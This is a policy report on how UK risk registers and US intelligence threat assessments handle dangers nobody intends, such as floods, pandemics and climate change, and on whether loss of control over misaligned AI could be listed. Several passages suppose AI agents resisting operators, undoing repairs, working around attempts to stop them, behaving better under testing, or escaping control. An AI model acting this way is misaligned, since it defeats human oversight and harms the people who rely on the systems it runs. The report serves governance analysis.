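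## How national risk registers treat threats and hazards

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies that could seriously harm the country, with estimates of how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Registers include both accidents and attacks, which nuclear and laboratory officials usually treat separately. A single list works because the people who use it, such as hospital managers and local emergency planners, mostly have to deal with consequences. For example, a hospital that loses electricity needs generators whether a storm or a saboteur brought down the power line.

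The UK Government's latest register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and is the public version of a classified assessment. It is good evidence that a government can rank dangers that involve an adversary alongside those that don't. A pandemic and a failure of the water supply are the two risks that combine the highest impact with a fairly high likelihood, and both score higher on impact than a terrorist attack in a public place.

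### How Britain scores a flood and an attack

For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version that remains plausible after they discount highly unlikely ones. In the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity for several weeks.

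Officials then score the scenario's impact from 1 to 5, considering harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Each step up the scale is large. In the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition, a score of 3 corresponds to 41 to 200 deaths or a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. A score of 4 corresponds to 201 to 1,000 deaths or billions of pounds, and a 5 to anything worse.

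The method for estimating likelihood depends on whether somebody means to cause the harm.

| | Flooding | Terrorist attack in a public place |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | Non-malicious | Malicious |
| Basis for the likelihood | Data, modelling and expert analysis | The attackers' intent and capability, and the target's vulnerability |
| Period | Five years | Two years |
| Likelihood in 2026 | 1–5%, a score of 3 | Over 25%, a score of 5 |
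| Impact in 2026 | 4 | 4 |

Officials plot malicious and non-malicious risks on the same matrix, but the government assesses the likelihood of malicious risks over two years rather than five because they can change much more quickly. A 5 per cent chance over five years is about a 2 per cent chance over two, so a malicious risk may be about two and a half times as frequent as a non-malicious risk with the same likelihood score.

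The verbal labels can mislead too. The government's guide calls a 5 to 25 per cent chance of a pandemic "high", and the BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) repeats the description. The same range is "highly unlikely" on the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use.

The single percentage for malicious risks is fairly new. In an internal guide from about 2016, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials gave hazards a "likelihood" and threats a "plausibility". The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre scored terrorists' intent and capability, and another security body usually scored their targets' vulnerability.

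Scores also depend on how closely officials have studied a risk. In 2025 they gave a failure of the water supply an impact of 1, the lowest score. In 2026 they raised it to 5 because further analysis had shown much greater effects on essential services. Officials may also underrate a danger that no department has studied closely.

### Where AI appears

Neither the 89 risks in the 2025 edition of the UK's National Risk Register nor the additions the government announced for 2026 include an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. Officials mostly discuss AI as something that changes other risks. According to the 2026 guide, AI can automate cyber attacks and make them easier for beginners. Darren Jones, a minister, made a similar point about criminals to parliament, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

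AI has its own chapter in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025), a companion document about 26 long-term dangers. The chapter covers biased results, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and a possible arms race. It mentions that AI may be "outpacing safety measures" but does not mention loss of control. Its diagram connects AI to two emergencies in the register, a cyber attack and an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and in both a person uses AI to do harm.

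The documents that UK emergency planners use leave out loss of control, even though part of the government studies it. In 2023 the UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* included a section on loss of control, while noting that some experts thought some AI risks were overstated. The House of Lords Library has also briefed peers on loss of control, describing its likelihood and impact as uncertain. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* itself lists the AI Security Institute's testing among its examples of what Britain is doing about AI.

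### What it means to call a danger chronic

The UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) defines an acute risk as a discrete event, such as a wildfire, that may need an emergency response. A chronic risk gradually wears down the country's economy, security or way of life, and officials respond to it mainly by changing policy.

Chronic risks can be severe. The same document estimates that drug-resistant infections kill 7,600 people a year in Britain, over seven times the number of deaths that would give an acute risk the top impact score. But drug resistance is not on the matrix, because officials think the usual probability estimates work poorly for such lasting and interconnected problems. They use workshops and future scenarios instead.

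The *Chronic Risks Analysis* encourages readers to imagine consequences 20 years ahead, compared with five for the register. That longer period would suit gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many sensible decisions to hand work to machines. Treating AI as a chronic risk suits a sudden failure much less well. If an AI agent that ran part of the electricity network began to resist its operators, they would need an emergency plan within hours. A chronic risk has no worst-case scenario like those in the register, so local planners have nothing specific to prepare for or rehearse.

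The 2026 rules require every department that updates a risk to show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to it. The department responsible for power cuts could therefore describe how a misaligned agent might cause one. A later internal guide, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also published, told departments how to score chronic risks by writing the scenario as an increase in the risk over a set period. Chronic risks dropped out of the classified assessment in 2022, and the separate analysis of them came three years later.

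### Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United States

Other governments draw the line between malicious and non-malicious dangers in different places. In 2020, Switzerland's civil protection office compared 44 dangers, grouped as natural, technological or societal. It estimated how often accidents and natural disasters would happen, but rated deliberate acts by their plausibility, as Britain used to. Harm from a misaligned AI would presumably count as an accident, so analysts would need to estimate its frequency, the figure they are least able to supply.

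Dutch officials took a more flexible approach to deliberate acts in their 2009 guidance. They could give an attack a medium likelihood without concrete signs that anyone was planning it, as long as experts found it conceivable. They used percentages for accidents and natural disasters. The scale for attacks would be easier to apply to loss of control over AI, even though that could happen without anyone intending it.

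The United States' 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment covered 23 kinds of event: nine natural, four technological or accidental, and ten adversarial or human-caused. The four technological events were a dam failure, a chemical release, a radiological release and accidental food contamination. The assessment classed cyber attacks as adversarial. Software that caused a disaster by itself therefore had no entry, even though the Department of Homeland Security's definition of a threat was broad enough to include it. American officials also left out long-term social and economic trends, much as the British now keep chronic risks off the matrix.

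Officials in all these countries could list a danger that nobody intended. They would not need a theory of a machine's goals to do so, but every method requires them to classify the danger before they estimate its likelihood.

### Whether loss of control could have an entry

The formal threshold for the British register is low. Under the 2016 guide, a hazard needed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. The later guide sets the threshold at 1 in 100,000 a year, which is almost exactly the same. Only threats require credible evidence of intent and capability. If an official put the yearly chance of a serious loss of control over AI at 1 in 1,000, that estimate would be 100 times the threshold for a hazard.

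But the official would also need evidence. Under the later guide, the government can set a risk aside if there is too little evidence to assess it. Scenarios must be based on suitable information, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. Changes to the register often follow events. Officials added "digital resilience failure" in 2026 after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and added the risk of a cyber attack on the water system after reports of real attacks.

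A precedent is helpful but not essential for including a risk in a register. No miscalculation has started a nuclear war, yet officials give a nuclear miscalculation between other countries the same scores as flooding. They also plan for "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, although earlier pandemics give them some idea of what to expect. Great uncertainty does not rule out an entry either. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the likelihood of a digital outage ranges from 1 per cent to over 25 per cent, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. Uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to omit loss of control over AI.

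A rule against duplicates may be a bigger obstacle. The register is meant to represent the main kinds of consequence, so officials can leave out a risk if its effects resemble those of a more likely one. They might decide that a power cut caused by an AI agent needs no entry because they already plan for power cuts. Leaving out a storm for that reason would be reasonable, because engineers can repair the lines once it has passed, but a misaligned agent might still be running and could undo the repairs. Disregarding causes lets officials list floods and terrorism together, but it can also hide what is new about the risk from misaligned AI.

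Classing misalignment as a non-malicious risk would create another difficulty. Analysts assess malicious risks by estimating intent, capability and vulnerability. For non-malicious risks they work from data and models, and the method doesn't require any of those estimates. For a misaligned agent, they could sensibly drop intent but would still want to know what the agent can do and which safeguards it could get past. The register sometimes lists the same target under both classes, as in 2025, when it had separate entries for a cyber attack on a retail bank and a technological failure at one. A bank's own agent that froze customers' accounts and then worked around attempts to stop it would share features with both.

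The classes are flexible, however. The 2025 edition put "malicious drone incident" under accidents and systems failures, so officials could probably include a risk that doesn't fit neatly into any one class.

The time limit matters more for AI than for floods. Suppose officials thought there was a 0.5 per cent chance of a serious loss of control in the next five years and a 20 per cent chance in the five years after that. They would give the risk a likelihood score of 2, which would not yet reflect the larger danger. Officials now update risks on a rolling basis, so the score would rise as the danger approached. But some preparations, such as replacing the control systems of a power network, could take longer than the warning allowed.

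Past records are also a poor guide when conditions are changing. According to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*, a flood once expected every hundred years now happens about every three years in some places. Past records are probably an even poorer guide to the risks from AI systems, which change much faster than rivers do.

Finally, a department has to be responsible for each risk. In the 2016 assessment, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, departments were responsible for identifying new risks in their own areas of expertise. The obvious department to take on loss of control of AI would be the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It set up the AI Security Institute, but it also wrote the government's plan to expand the use of AI, so it might prefer remedies that did not slow the industry. In a blackout, the energy department would concentrate on restoring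 power, and a security agency might look for a hacker first.

Pandemic risk had a lead department and ranked high in the register for years, but Britain was still badly prepared when Covid-19 arrived. Before 2023, planners based their pandemic scenario on an illness like influenza. The UK Government (2025) has kept the system of lead departments since the Covid-19 inquiry because, it says, they have the expertise and contacts. The Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, now shares the lead on emergencies that affect the whole country. This should help with an AI failure that spreads across several sectors, provided somebody has identified the risk beforehand.

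The method may change. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, an outside review, recommended using scenarios to explore uncertainty. The academy and the government have since started work on a pilot that would compare a wider range of scenarios with the country's ability to respond to them. Separately, the UK Government (2026) is reviewing the main method, including the use of more than one scenario for each risk, and plans to make changes from 2027. An approach like the pilot's could let officials check whether they could shut down an AI agent that runs part of the power network before they agree on how likely they are to need to do so.

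## How intelligence agencies have assessed climate change and pandemics

Officials who compile a risk register plan mainly for the consequences of an emergency. Intelligence agencies are supposed to warn political leaders while they can still prevent one, and most of their experience is of warning about people. Gregory Treverton, an American scholar of intelligence, calls dangers that nobody intends "threats without threateners", a phrase he used as the title of a 2012 paper for the RAND Corporation. He had already described a range of threats in *Intelligence for an Age of Terror*, from those with threateners to those without, such as pestilence. He later chaired the National Intelligence Council, which writes the American agencies' joint long-range assessments.

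Pandemics and climate change are the best-documented cases. American intelligence agencies have assessed both under presidents of both parties, so the record shows how well the agencies described the dangers, whether their warnings changed policy, and whether they kept assessing these subjects after a change of government.

Treverton's distinction between puzzles and mysteries helps explain what happened. The number of warheads on a Soviet missile was a puzzle, because somebody in Moscow knew the answer and a spy could steal it. No stolen document can settle a mystery, such as the date of the next pandemic. Once a new disease is spreading, however, its location and death rate are puzzles, because a doctor somewhere knows part of the answer.

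### Deudney's objection

As the Cold War ended, some American writers wanted governments to treat environmental damage as a national security matter. Jessica Tuchman Mathews argued for this in the article "Redefining Security", and the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued against it in 1990. CNAS's *Reading Old Magazines* (2009) traces the think tank's programme on natural resources to this debate.

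Deudney thought pollution and war had little in common. Disease, ageing and accidents kill people too, and if a government called everything harmful a security threat, the term would lose its meaning. Environmental damage crosses borders, and the people who cause it often live in the same country as those it harms. Unlike a military attack, it is rarely intentional. Armed forces, which are secretive, centralised and trained to kill, are also poorly prepared to change how millions of people farm, build houses and treat their waste.

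He also worried about the emotions that national security arouses. They depend on a division between "us" and "them", but he wrote that in environmental matters the enemy is "we". Americans might care more about deforestation in Brazil than about restoring their own forests. Alarm also fades quickly and encourages bad crash programmes, such as the American plan to make synthetic fuel during the energy crisis of the 1970s.

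Another sceptic, Marc Levy, pointed out that American officials responded effectively to the thinning of the ozone layer in the late 1980s without calling it a security issue. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?*, Levy thought the response might have been effective partly because officials saw the thinning as a problem of public health and hazardous chemicals.

The Clinton administration sided with Mathews. The offices it created included one for "Environmental Security" at the Pentagon and a directorate for global environmental affairs at the National Security Council, according to the Wilson Center.

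### The infectious disease estimate of 2000

In January 2000 the National Intelligence Council published *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (Noah and Fidas, 2000), a forecast covering the next 20 years. Noah and Fidas reported that infectious diseases had caused between a quarter and a third of the world's 54 million deaths in 1998. They discussed tuberculosis, malaria, hepatitis and measles one by one, and blamed travel, land use and the misuse of antibiotics as much as changes in the microbes. They also cited the US Institute of Medicine's opinion that the next major threat might be a germ nobody had yet recognised. They thought an effective global system for detecting outbreaks was probably at least a decade away.

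The analysts gave nearly as much attention to what disease would do to states and armies. They used projections in which AIDS lowered Botswana's 2010 life expectancy from 66 years to 38. They feared that political groups would exploit children orphaned by AIDS, and that armies would lose officers who were hard to replace. They called the relationship between disease and political instability "indirect but real".

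*The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States*, a National Intelligence Estimate published in January 2000, set out three scenarios for the next 20 years. It rated as most likely a decade of deterioration, led by AIDS, followed by limited improvement. AIDS deaths did peak in the mid-2000s and then fall as treatment spread. The forecast made an exception for "a deadly and highly infectious new disease", and COVID-19 was spreading from Wuhan when the forecast period ended in January 2020.

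Much of the policy came before the estimate, so the estimate is hard to credit with changing it. President Clinton had ordered a more focused approach to infectious disease in 1996, and the State Department had announced its second major AIDS initiative in December 1999. In April 2000, the *Washington Post* reported that the administration had formally determined that AIDS was a threat to national security.

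AIDS remained on the agenda after the presidency changed parties. George W. Bush launched a much larger AIDS programme in 2003, but he presented it as a work of mercy, and campaigners and cheaper drugs probably did more to bring it about than intelligence analysts.

### Why the warnings did not produce action

In January 2019 the Director of National Intelligence told Congress that the United States remained vulnerable to "the next flu pandemic or large-scale outbreak of a contagious disease". In *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, Erik Dahl (2020) compares the failure to stop COVID-19 a year later with the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. Dahl finds that leaders had plenty of general warning before both disasters but no specific intelligence until it was too late, and that they were not receptive to the warnings they received.

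A president can't work out from a general warning what to do this week. The same 2019 testimony also covered cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change, and nobody could have acted decisively on all of them.

Specific information about a new disease comes mostly from doctors and public health agencies. In China, bureaucracy and fear of upsetting Beijing blocked reports of COVID-19 during the first weeks. An American programme that looked for animal viruses that could infect people had lost its funding in September 2019. By late January or early February 2020, the virus was probably spreading in the United States at levels too low for monitoring systems to detect.

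An intelligence briefer first told President Trump about the virus on 23 January and, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), said it did not appear that deadly. By 7 February Trump was telling the journalist Bob Woodward that it was deadlier than even a strenuous flu, but he did not take decisive action. Dahl thinks Trump was much less receptive than Bush had been in 2001. But Trump's failings cannot explain why many other governments and American states were also slow.

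In *Intelligence Lessons From COVID*, Paul Pope (2020) calls the response to COVID an intelligence failure even if the facts analysts reported were generally correct, because facts have value only if they persuade someone to act. This seems too harsh, since it would make analysts responsible whenever a leader ignores them.

Leaders also have a personal reason to ignore this kind of warning: they would pay for the precautions now, and a successor would probably get the benefit. If the chance of a severe pandemic is 2 per cent a year, a president who does nothing has a 92 per cent chance of finishing a four-year term without one, but a country that does nothing for 20 years has about a one in three chance of being hit.

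### From the virus to China

Dahl advised intelligence agencies to focus on what they do better than doctors, especially finding out what other governments are hiding. The agencies therefore had good reason to study China's conduct. In 2021 they spent 90 days reviewing the origin of the virus, and ODNI released a declassified assessment that October, as Intelligence Community News reported in *ODNI releases declassified COVID-19 assessment*.

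By 2025, ODNI was treating the pandemic as part of the threat from China. Its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) arranges threats "by actor or perpetrator". The discussion of COVID-19 is in the chapter on China and does not consider which disease might come next. ODNI criticised Beijing for silencing the first doctors and for failing to cooperate fully with investigators, and reported the CIA's view that the virus was more likely to have come from research than from nature. It also described China's power over medical supplies, noting that American imports of Chinese pharmaceuticals had grown from $2.1 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022.

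Even the CIA's preferred explanation, a research-related origin, does not require anyone to have intended harm. ODNI says this could mean a laboratory incident or a scientist catching the virus while collecting samples from wild animals. China's government may have made the outbreak worse by hiding it, but that is different from wanting a pandemic.

In December 2025 Congress ordered the agencies to review their intelligence on the origin of COVID-19 for release, including anything on Chinese efforts to obstruct investigations. Nearly 400 pages came out in June 2026. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, they include a May 2020 assessment from Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory. Its analysts gave equal weight to a natural origin, the accidental release of a natural virus, and the accidental release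 of a modified one.

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, said the documents showed that the health official Anthony Fauci had influenced intelligence assessments of Covid's origin and later denied such contacts under oath (IANS, 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments*). The records show less than she claimed. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that had sued for records on the virus's origin, found that officials had received briefings from Fauci but decided in 2021 not to ask him to review an assessment because of his apparent conflict of interest. In November 2026, a retired CIA officer was still disputing ODNI's claim that it could release no more records (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

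Knowing whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak or a natural infection would help to prevent another pandemic, because it would show whether stricter laboratory safety or closer monitoring of animals is needed. But the published assessments now contain very little about future outbreaks. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has no section on health. It mentions Ebola and mpox in one sentence of the part on Africa, and the accidental release of pathogens in one clause of the part on weapons of mass destruction. Analysts may be doing more in secret, but ODNI's public statements about disease fit Deudney's fear that people would become preoccupied with harm from abroad.

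### Climate change as a "threat multiplier"

In June 2008 Thomas Fingar, then chairman of the National Intelligence Council, described to Congress a classified assessment of how climate change could affect American interests up to 2030. His analysts relied on the United Nations climate panel for most of the science. They thought climate change alone was unlikely to make any state fail by then, but expected it to worsen poverty, social tension and weak government.

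A group of retired American generals and admirals had popularised a name for this effect a year earlier, when they called climate change a "threat multiplier". For example, a drought may ruin herders in a country where insurgents are already looking for recruits. Although no one intends the drought as a threat, a security analyst can write about it alongside the insurgency because it may help the insurgents recruit.

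The phrase "threat multiplier" made climate change easier to discuss in defence ministries, but it leaves out harm that does not make another threat worse. For example, a heatwave in Chicago killed more than 700 people in 1995 without helping any enemy of the United States. Agencies that collect foreign intelligence can fairly reply that domestic heatwaves are outside their remit.

President Biden ordered a National Intelligence Estimate on climate change, the most authoritative kind of joint assessment, a week after he took office. The council published it in October 2021 with three key judgements about the period to 2040:

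- Countries will argue more about who should cut emissions and how fast, and will compete over minerals and clean technology.
- The physical effects will aggravate disputes between countries, for instance over water, migration and the Arctic.
- Developing countries will suffer most and become more prone to instability. The council named 11 that particularly worried it, including Afghanistan, Pakistan and Haiti.

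The council could describe warming itself and predicted that countries would probably miss the Paris agreement's temperature goals. But all its key judgements dealt at least partly with rivalry, conflict or instability.

As with AIDS, the president's interest came before the warning, so the estimate is weak evidence that intelligence changes policy. Earlier efforts did not last. The CIA opened a climate centre in 2009 and closed it in 2012, while Barack Obama was still president. In 2016 Obama ordered agencies to consider climate change in national security planning, and Trump revoked the order in March 2017.

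### What survived the change of government

At first, the assessments held up better than the policies. In the 2019 edition, written during Trump's first term, the agencies warned that climate hazards were intensifying and threatening "infrastructure, health, and water and food security" (quoted in Erin Sikorsky, 2026, *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*).

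In 2025, for the first time in over a decade, the annual assessment did not mention climate change. It listed drug cartels first, apparently also for the first time, according to Global Relay's *Lethal drugs the focus of Annual Threat Assessment from US Intelligence*. The 2026 edition did not mention climate change either.

ODNI dropped climate change from its threat assessments but still covered effects that involved a rival or the border. In 2025 it discussed melting Arctic ice as an opportunity for China to gain shipping routes and minerals. In 2026 it predicted that extreme weather would continue to drive migration, particularly from Central America. It also noted Chinese interest in more accessible Arctic shipping lanes but, as Sikorsky points out, did not explain why they were becoming accessible.

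Gabbard said the 2026 assessment followed the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 2026 threat assessment* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this, since the assessment concentrates on direct threats over the next year and its foreword warns against treating every problem in the world as equally important to the United States. But the 2019 edition, also an annual assessment under Trump, included climate change.

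Sikorsky, who used to work at the National Intelligence Council, regards the omission as political. Her best evidence is that in 2025 Gabbard gutted the council's office that covered climate and the environment, accusing it of pursuing a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. Replacing experienced analysts would take a later president much longer than restoring a missing paragraph. Sikorsky wants allies that once relied on American work to produce more of their own. Germany published an intelligence assessment of climate risk in 2024, and Australia has completed one but not released it.

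Analysts had spent years connecting climate change to instability, migration and great-power competition, but it was still dropped from the assessments when a government that disliked the subject came to power. Describing climate change as a threat may have helped to get it into the assessments, but political support mattered more for keeping it there.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

These cases show that intelligence agencies can describe a danger that doesn't come from an enemy. The cases are less useful for predicting how agencies will treat misaligned AI, because it differs from a virus and the climate in important ways.

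| | Pandemic | Climate change | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it responds to defences | It can evolve, but cannot plan | It does not try to get around them | It may plan a way around them |
| Who produces it | Nature, or an accident in research | Almost everyone who uses fossil fuels | A small number of companies |
| Who sees the first evidence | Doctors and laboratories, often abroad | Scientists, who usually publish it | Mainly the companies and their customers |
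| What a precaution may cost | Money for vaccines and monitoring | Changes to energy and farming | Delay in a race with rivals |

Intelligence agencies might find a capable AI system a more familiar subject than climate change or a pandemic because it can plan. Treverton observes that terrorists shape their attacks around a country's weaknesses, whereas analysts could largely assume that the Soviet Union did not. Analysts who study terrorists already expect a target to hide and adapt. Unlike a virus, an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. Specific warning, which Dahl found missing before COVID-19, could therefore be harder to obtain from the system itself.

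Information about misaligned AI could be easier to obtain from AI companies than information about the Wuhan outbreak was from China, because American officials do not need spies to read an American developer's incident logs. But the developer's staff may fear upsetting their managers or investors, much as Chinese doctors and officials feared upsetting Beijing.

Deudney's doubts about military organisations apply only partly to AI. Reducing pollution means changing almost everybody's habits, but a government could inspect every leading American AI developer with a fairly small staff, so secrecy and central control are less of a handicap. His worry about "us" and "them" applies more strongly, because the US government wants American companies to beat Chinese ones and may not welcome a warning that American products are dangerous.

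Climate change and pandemics also involve that conflict of interest. The 2026 assessment treats foreign oil and gas largely as an opportunity for the United States, and the US government funded some of the coronavirus research in Wuhan. But warming is a by-product of selling energy, and no government gains an advantage from being the first to have an outbreak. With AI, the capabilities that make a system dangerous may be the same ones the government wants American companies to develop first.

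The developer's nationality could therefore decide where an AI accident appears in a threat assessment. If a Chinese model escaped its operators' control, ODNI could report it in the chapter on China, as it did with COVID-19. A similar escape by an American model would be harder to place in a report mainly about foreign threats, even though the 2026 edition calls it essential that humans keep control of AI.

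## What US threat assessments and security strategies say about AI

US intelligence agencies publish a threat assessment every year to tell Congress and the public what endangers the country. The president's National Security Strategy and the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy set out what the government plans to do about these threats. Since 2022, these documents have often discussed competition with China and the misuse of AI, but they have given much less space to harm that AI systems could cause without anyone misusing them. The 2026 threat assessment includes a short sentence about human control of AI, and nothing quite like it appears in the three previous editions.

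### The assessments of 2023 to 2025

The 2023 assessment, presented by Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, came closer to addressing misaligned AI than the next two did. The agencies warned that new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, were spreading faster than companies and governments could "prevent dangerous outcomes". They also thought that combining fast computers, large data sets and machine learning could have consequences nobody had yet identified. Both warnings would cover a misaligned system, but most of the details that followed were about adversaries. For example, foreign intelligence services were buying advanced tools on the open market, and China had 173 of the world's most powerful supercomputers while the United States had 128.

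The *2024 Intelligence Community Annual Threat Assessment* (2024) opened its technology section with a similar sentence. This time the agencies worried that companies and governments would find it hard to shape norms on "civil liberties, privacy, and ethics", and they no longer mentioned dangerous outcomes. The change may have been only editorial, but it gave readers less reason to think about accidents.

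The 2024 edition warned of AI's "unintended consequences", such as deepfakes, misinformation, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. These are mostly cases of misuse, because somebody usually intends them even if the model's developers may not. In the chapter on China, ODNI listed intellectual property theft, hacking and illicit purchases among the ways Beijing was trying to speed up its technological progress.

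In 2025 ODNI arranged the whole assessment by actor, and AI no longer appeared in a general section on technology. The chapter on China described a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. It said the Chinese armed forces probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and help attack computer networks. ODNI also reported that China had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property, and that as many as 80 per cent of American economic espionage cases, as of 2021, involved Chinese entities. The table of contents listed criminals, terrorists, four hostile states and cooperation among those states, and none of these headings covered an AI system that goes wrong by itself.

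### The 2026 warning about human control

ODNI brought back a technology chapter in its 2026 threat assessment and put it ahead of the chapters on weapons and regional threats. The chapter is more prominent than the technology sections in the 2023 and 2024 assessments. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, overlooks those sections in calling the 2026 chapter the first dedicated section on technological challenges.

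The chapter contains two warnings about control. In the first, ODNI calls it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". This comes after ODNI describes AI as "a defining technology for the 21st century" and mentions the excitement about models that generate text, images and video. Nothing in that paragraph limits the warning to weapons, so it concerns AI in general.

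The second warning is narrower. ODNI says that armed forces already use AI to choose targets, and that it could help design weapons, influence cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. It adds that intelligence analysts use AI to make sense of huge data sets. It says these applications require "careful human engineering to appropriately mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before they are widely deployed. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes this as a warning about autonomy in warfare. Most of the examples are military, but the warning also covers AI used for intelligence analysis.

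In ODNI's threat assessment, five or six of the 15 sentences under the heading "AI" are about competition between countries. ODNI calls China "the most capable competitor" and attributes its progress to talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. It also worries that other powers' progress is eroding American advantages. The section does not mention theft, which the two previous editions stressed.

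The warnings also lack most of what makes a threat assessment useful. The agencies recommend a precaution against people losing control of an AI system, but they don't estimate how likely this is, when it might happen or what the first signs would be. Elsewhere in the report, they do make such estimates, forecasting that the number of missiles threatening the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

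Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, went further when she presented the report to the Senate intelligence committee on 18 March. She said humans must stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She describes the machines themselves as the threat, and "autonomously" suggests that they could act without a person directing them.

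Gabbard had told the senators that she was presenting the agencies' assessment, not her own opinions. But she introduced many of her claims with "the IC [intelligence community] assesses" and did not do so for this one, so it is unclear whether analysts had reached a judgement about autonomous machines or a speechwriter had strengthened the report's wording.

Gabbard's prepared text, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), went straight from this warning to China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. In the Senate she omitted that aim and went directly to the "serious risks" of using AI on a large scale. The spoken version therefore separates the danger from the race with China more clearly than the written one.

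Readers may attribute an AI threat to an enemy country even when officials have not named one. Gabbard also mentioned an August 2025 extortion campaign in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool against governments, hospitals and religious institutions. Neither version of her opening statement names a country, but Defense One reported that China had run the operation.

### The strategies and the AI policy documents

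President Biden's National Security Strategy of October 2022 described China as the only competitor with both the intent to reshape the international order and, increasingly, the power to do it. This description applies the threat formula of intent and capability to a country. The strategy treated AI mainly as a technology in which America had to invest and keep its lead. It also promised the armed forces "trusted artificial intelligence" but did not explain what might make AI untrustworthy.

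Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI was much more specific. It required the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other models that could. The cyber and weapons tests are about misuse, while the tests for autonomous behavior and automated development could reveal a danger from the model itself. However, a model that can act maliciously by itself may do so only because somebody tells it to.

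The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for global dominance, but it also has a section on interpretability, control and robustness. It says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. CNAS similarly argues that a lack of trust limits the military value of AI. The plan recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It also calls for evaluators to check Chinese models for "alignment" with Communist Party talking points, a quite different use of the word.

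Trump's National Security Strategy, published late in 2025, returned to a narrower view. It calls for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to lead the world, and lists AI among the technologies that will decide the future of military power. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 contains little about AI and presents it mainly as something for the defence industry to adopt. The National Interest (2026), a foreign policy magazine, called the 2026 threat assessment "sharper and more strategically sound" than the intelligence analysis in either strategy.

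In the table, a dash means that the document says nothing notable on the subject in connection with AI or related technology.

| Document | Rivals | Theft | Misuse | Accidents | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security strategy, 2022 | Technological competition with China | Intellectual property | Surveillance and repression | Promises "trusted" AI | – |
| Threat assessment, 2023 | Adversaries' computing and data | Americans' health and genetic data | Disinformation and espionage | "Dangerous outcomes", unspecified | – |
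| Threat assessment, 2024 | China's AI for surveillance and weapons | Intellectual property | Deepfakes, viruses, chemical weapons | "Unintended consequences", mostly misuse | – |
| AI memorandum, 2024 | Keeping America's lead | Espionage against AI developers | Cyber, biological and chemical attacks | Covered along with misuse | Tests for autonomous malicious behaviour |
| Threat assessment, 2025 | China's plan to lead by 2030 | Intellectual property | Fake news and network attacks | – | – |
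| AI Action Plan, 2025 | A race for dominance | Protecting AI companies from hackers and insiders | Cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction | Unpredictable models in defence | Research on controlling AI |
| Security strategy, 2025 | American technology and standards to lead | Intellectual property | – | – | – |
| Defense strategy, 2026 | AI to strengthen the defence industry | – | – | – | – |
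| Threat assessment, 2026 | China the most capable competitor | – | Cyber operations | Autonomy in defence and intelligence systems | Humans must keep control |

All but one of these documents treat AI mainly as an advantage to win or keep, or as a tool that people use. Loss of control comes up most clearly in the 2024 memorandum, which covers only AI and assigns a task to a specific agency.

### What Congress has proposed and enacted

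Congress's defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist now, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). The committee's work includes reducing the risks of such systems and tracking adversaries' progress towards them, so it could choose to address misalignment. The act also requires a security framework for the Pentagon's AI suppliers that covers theft, tampering and disloyal staff.

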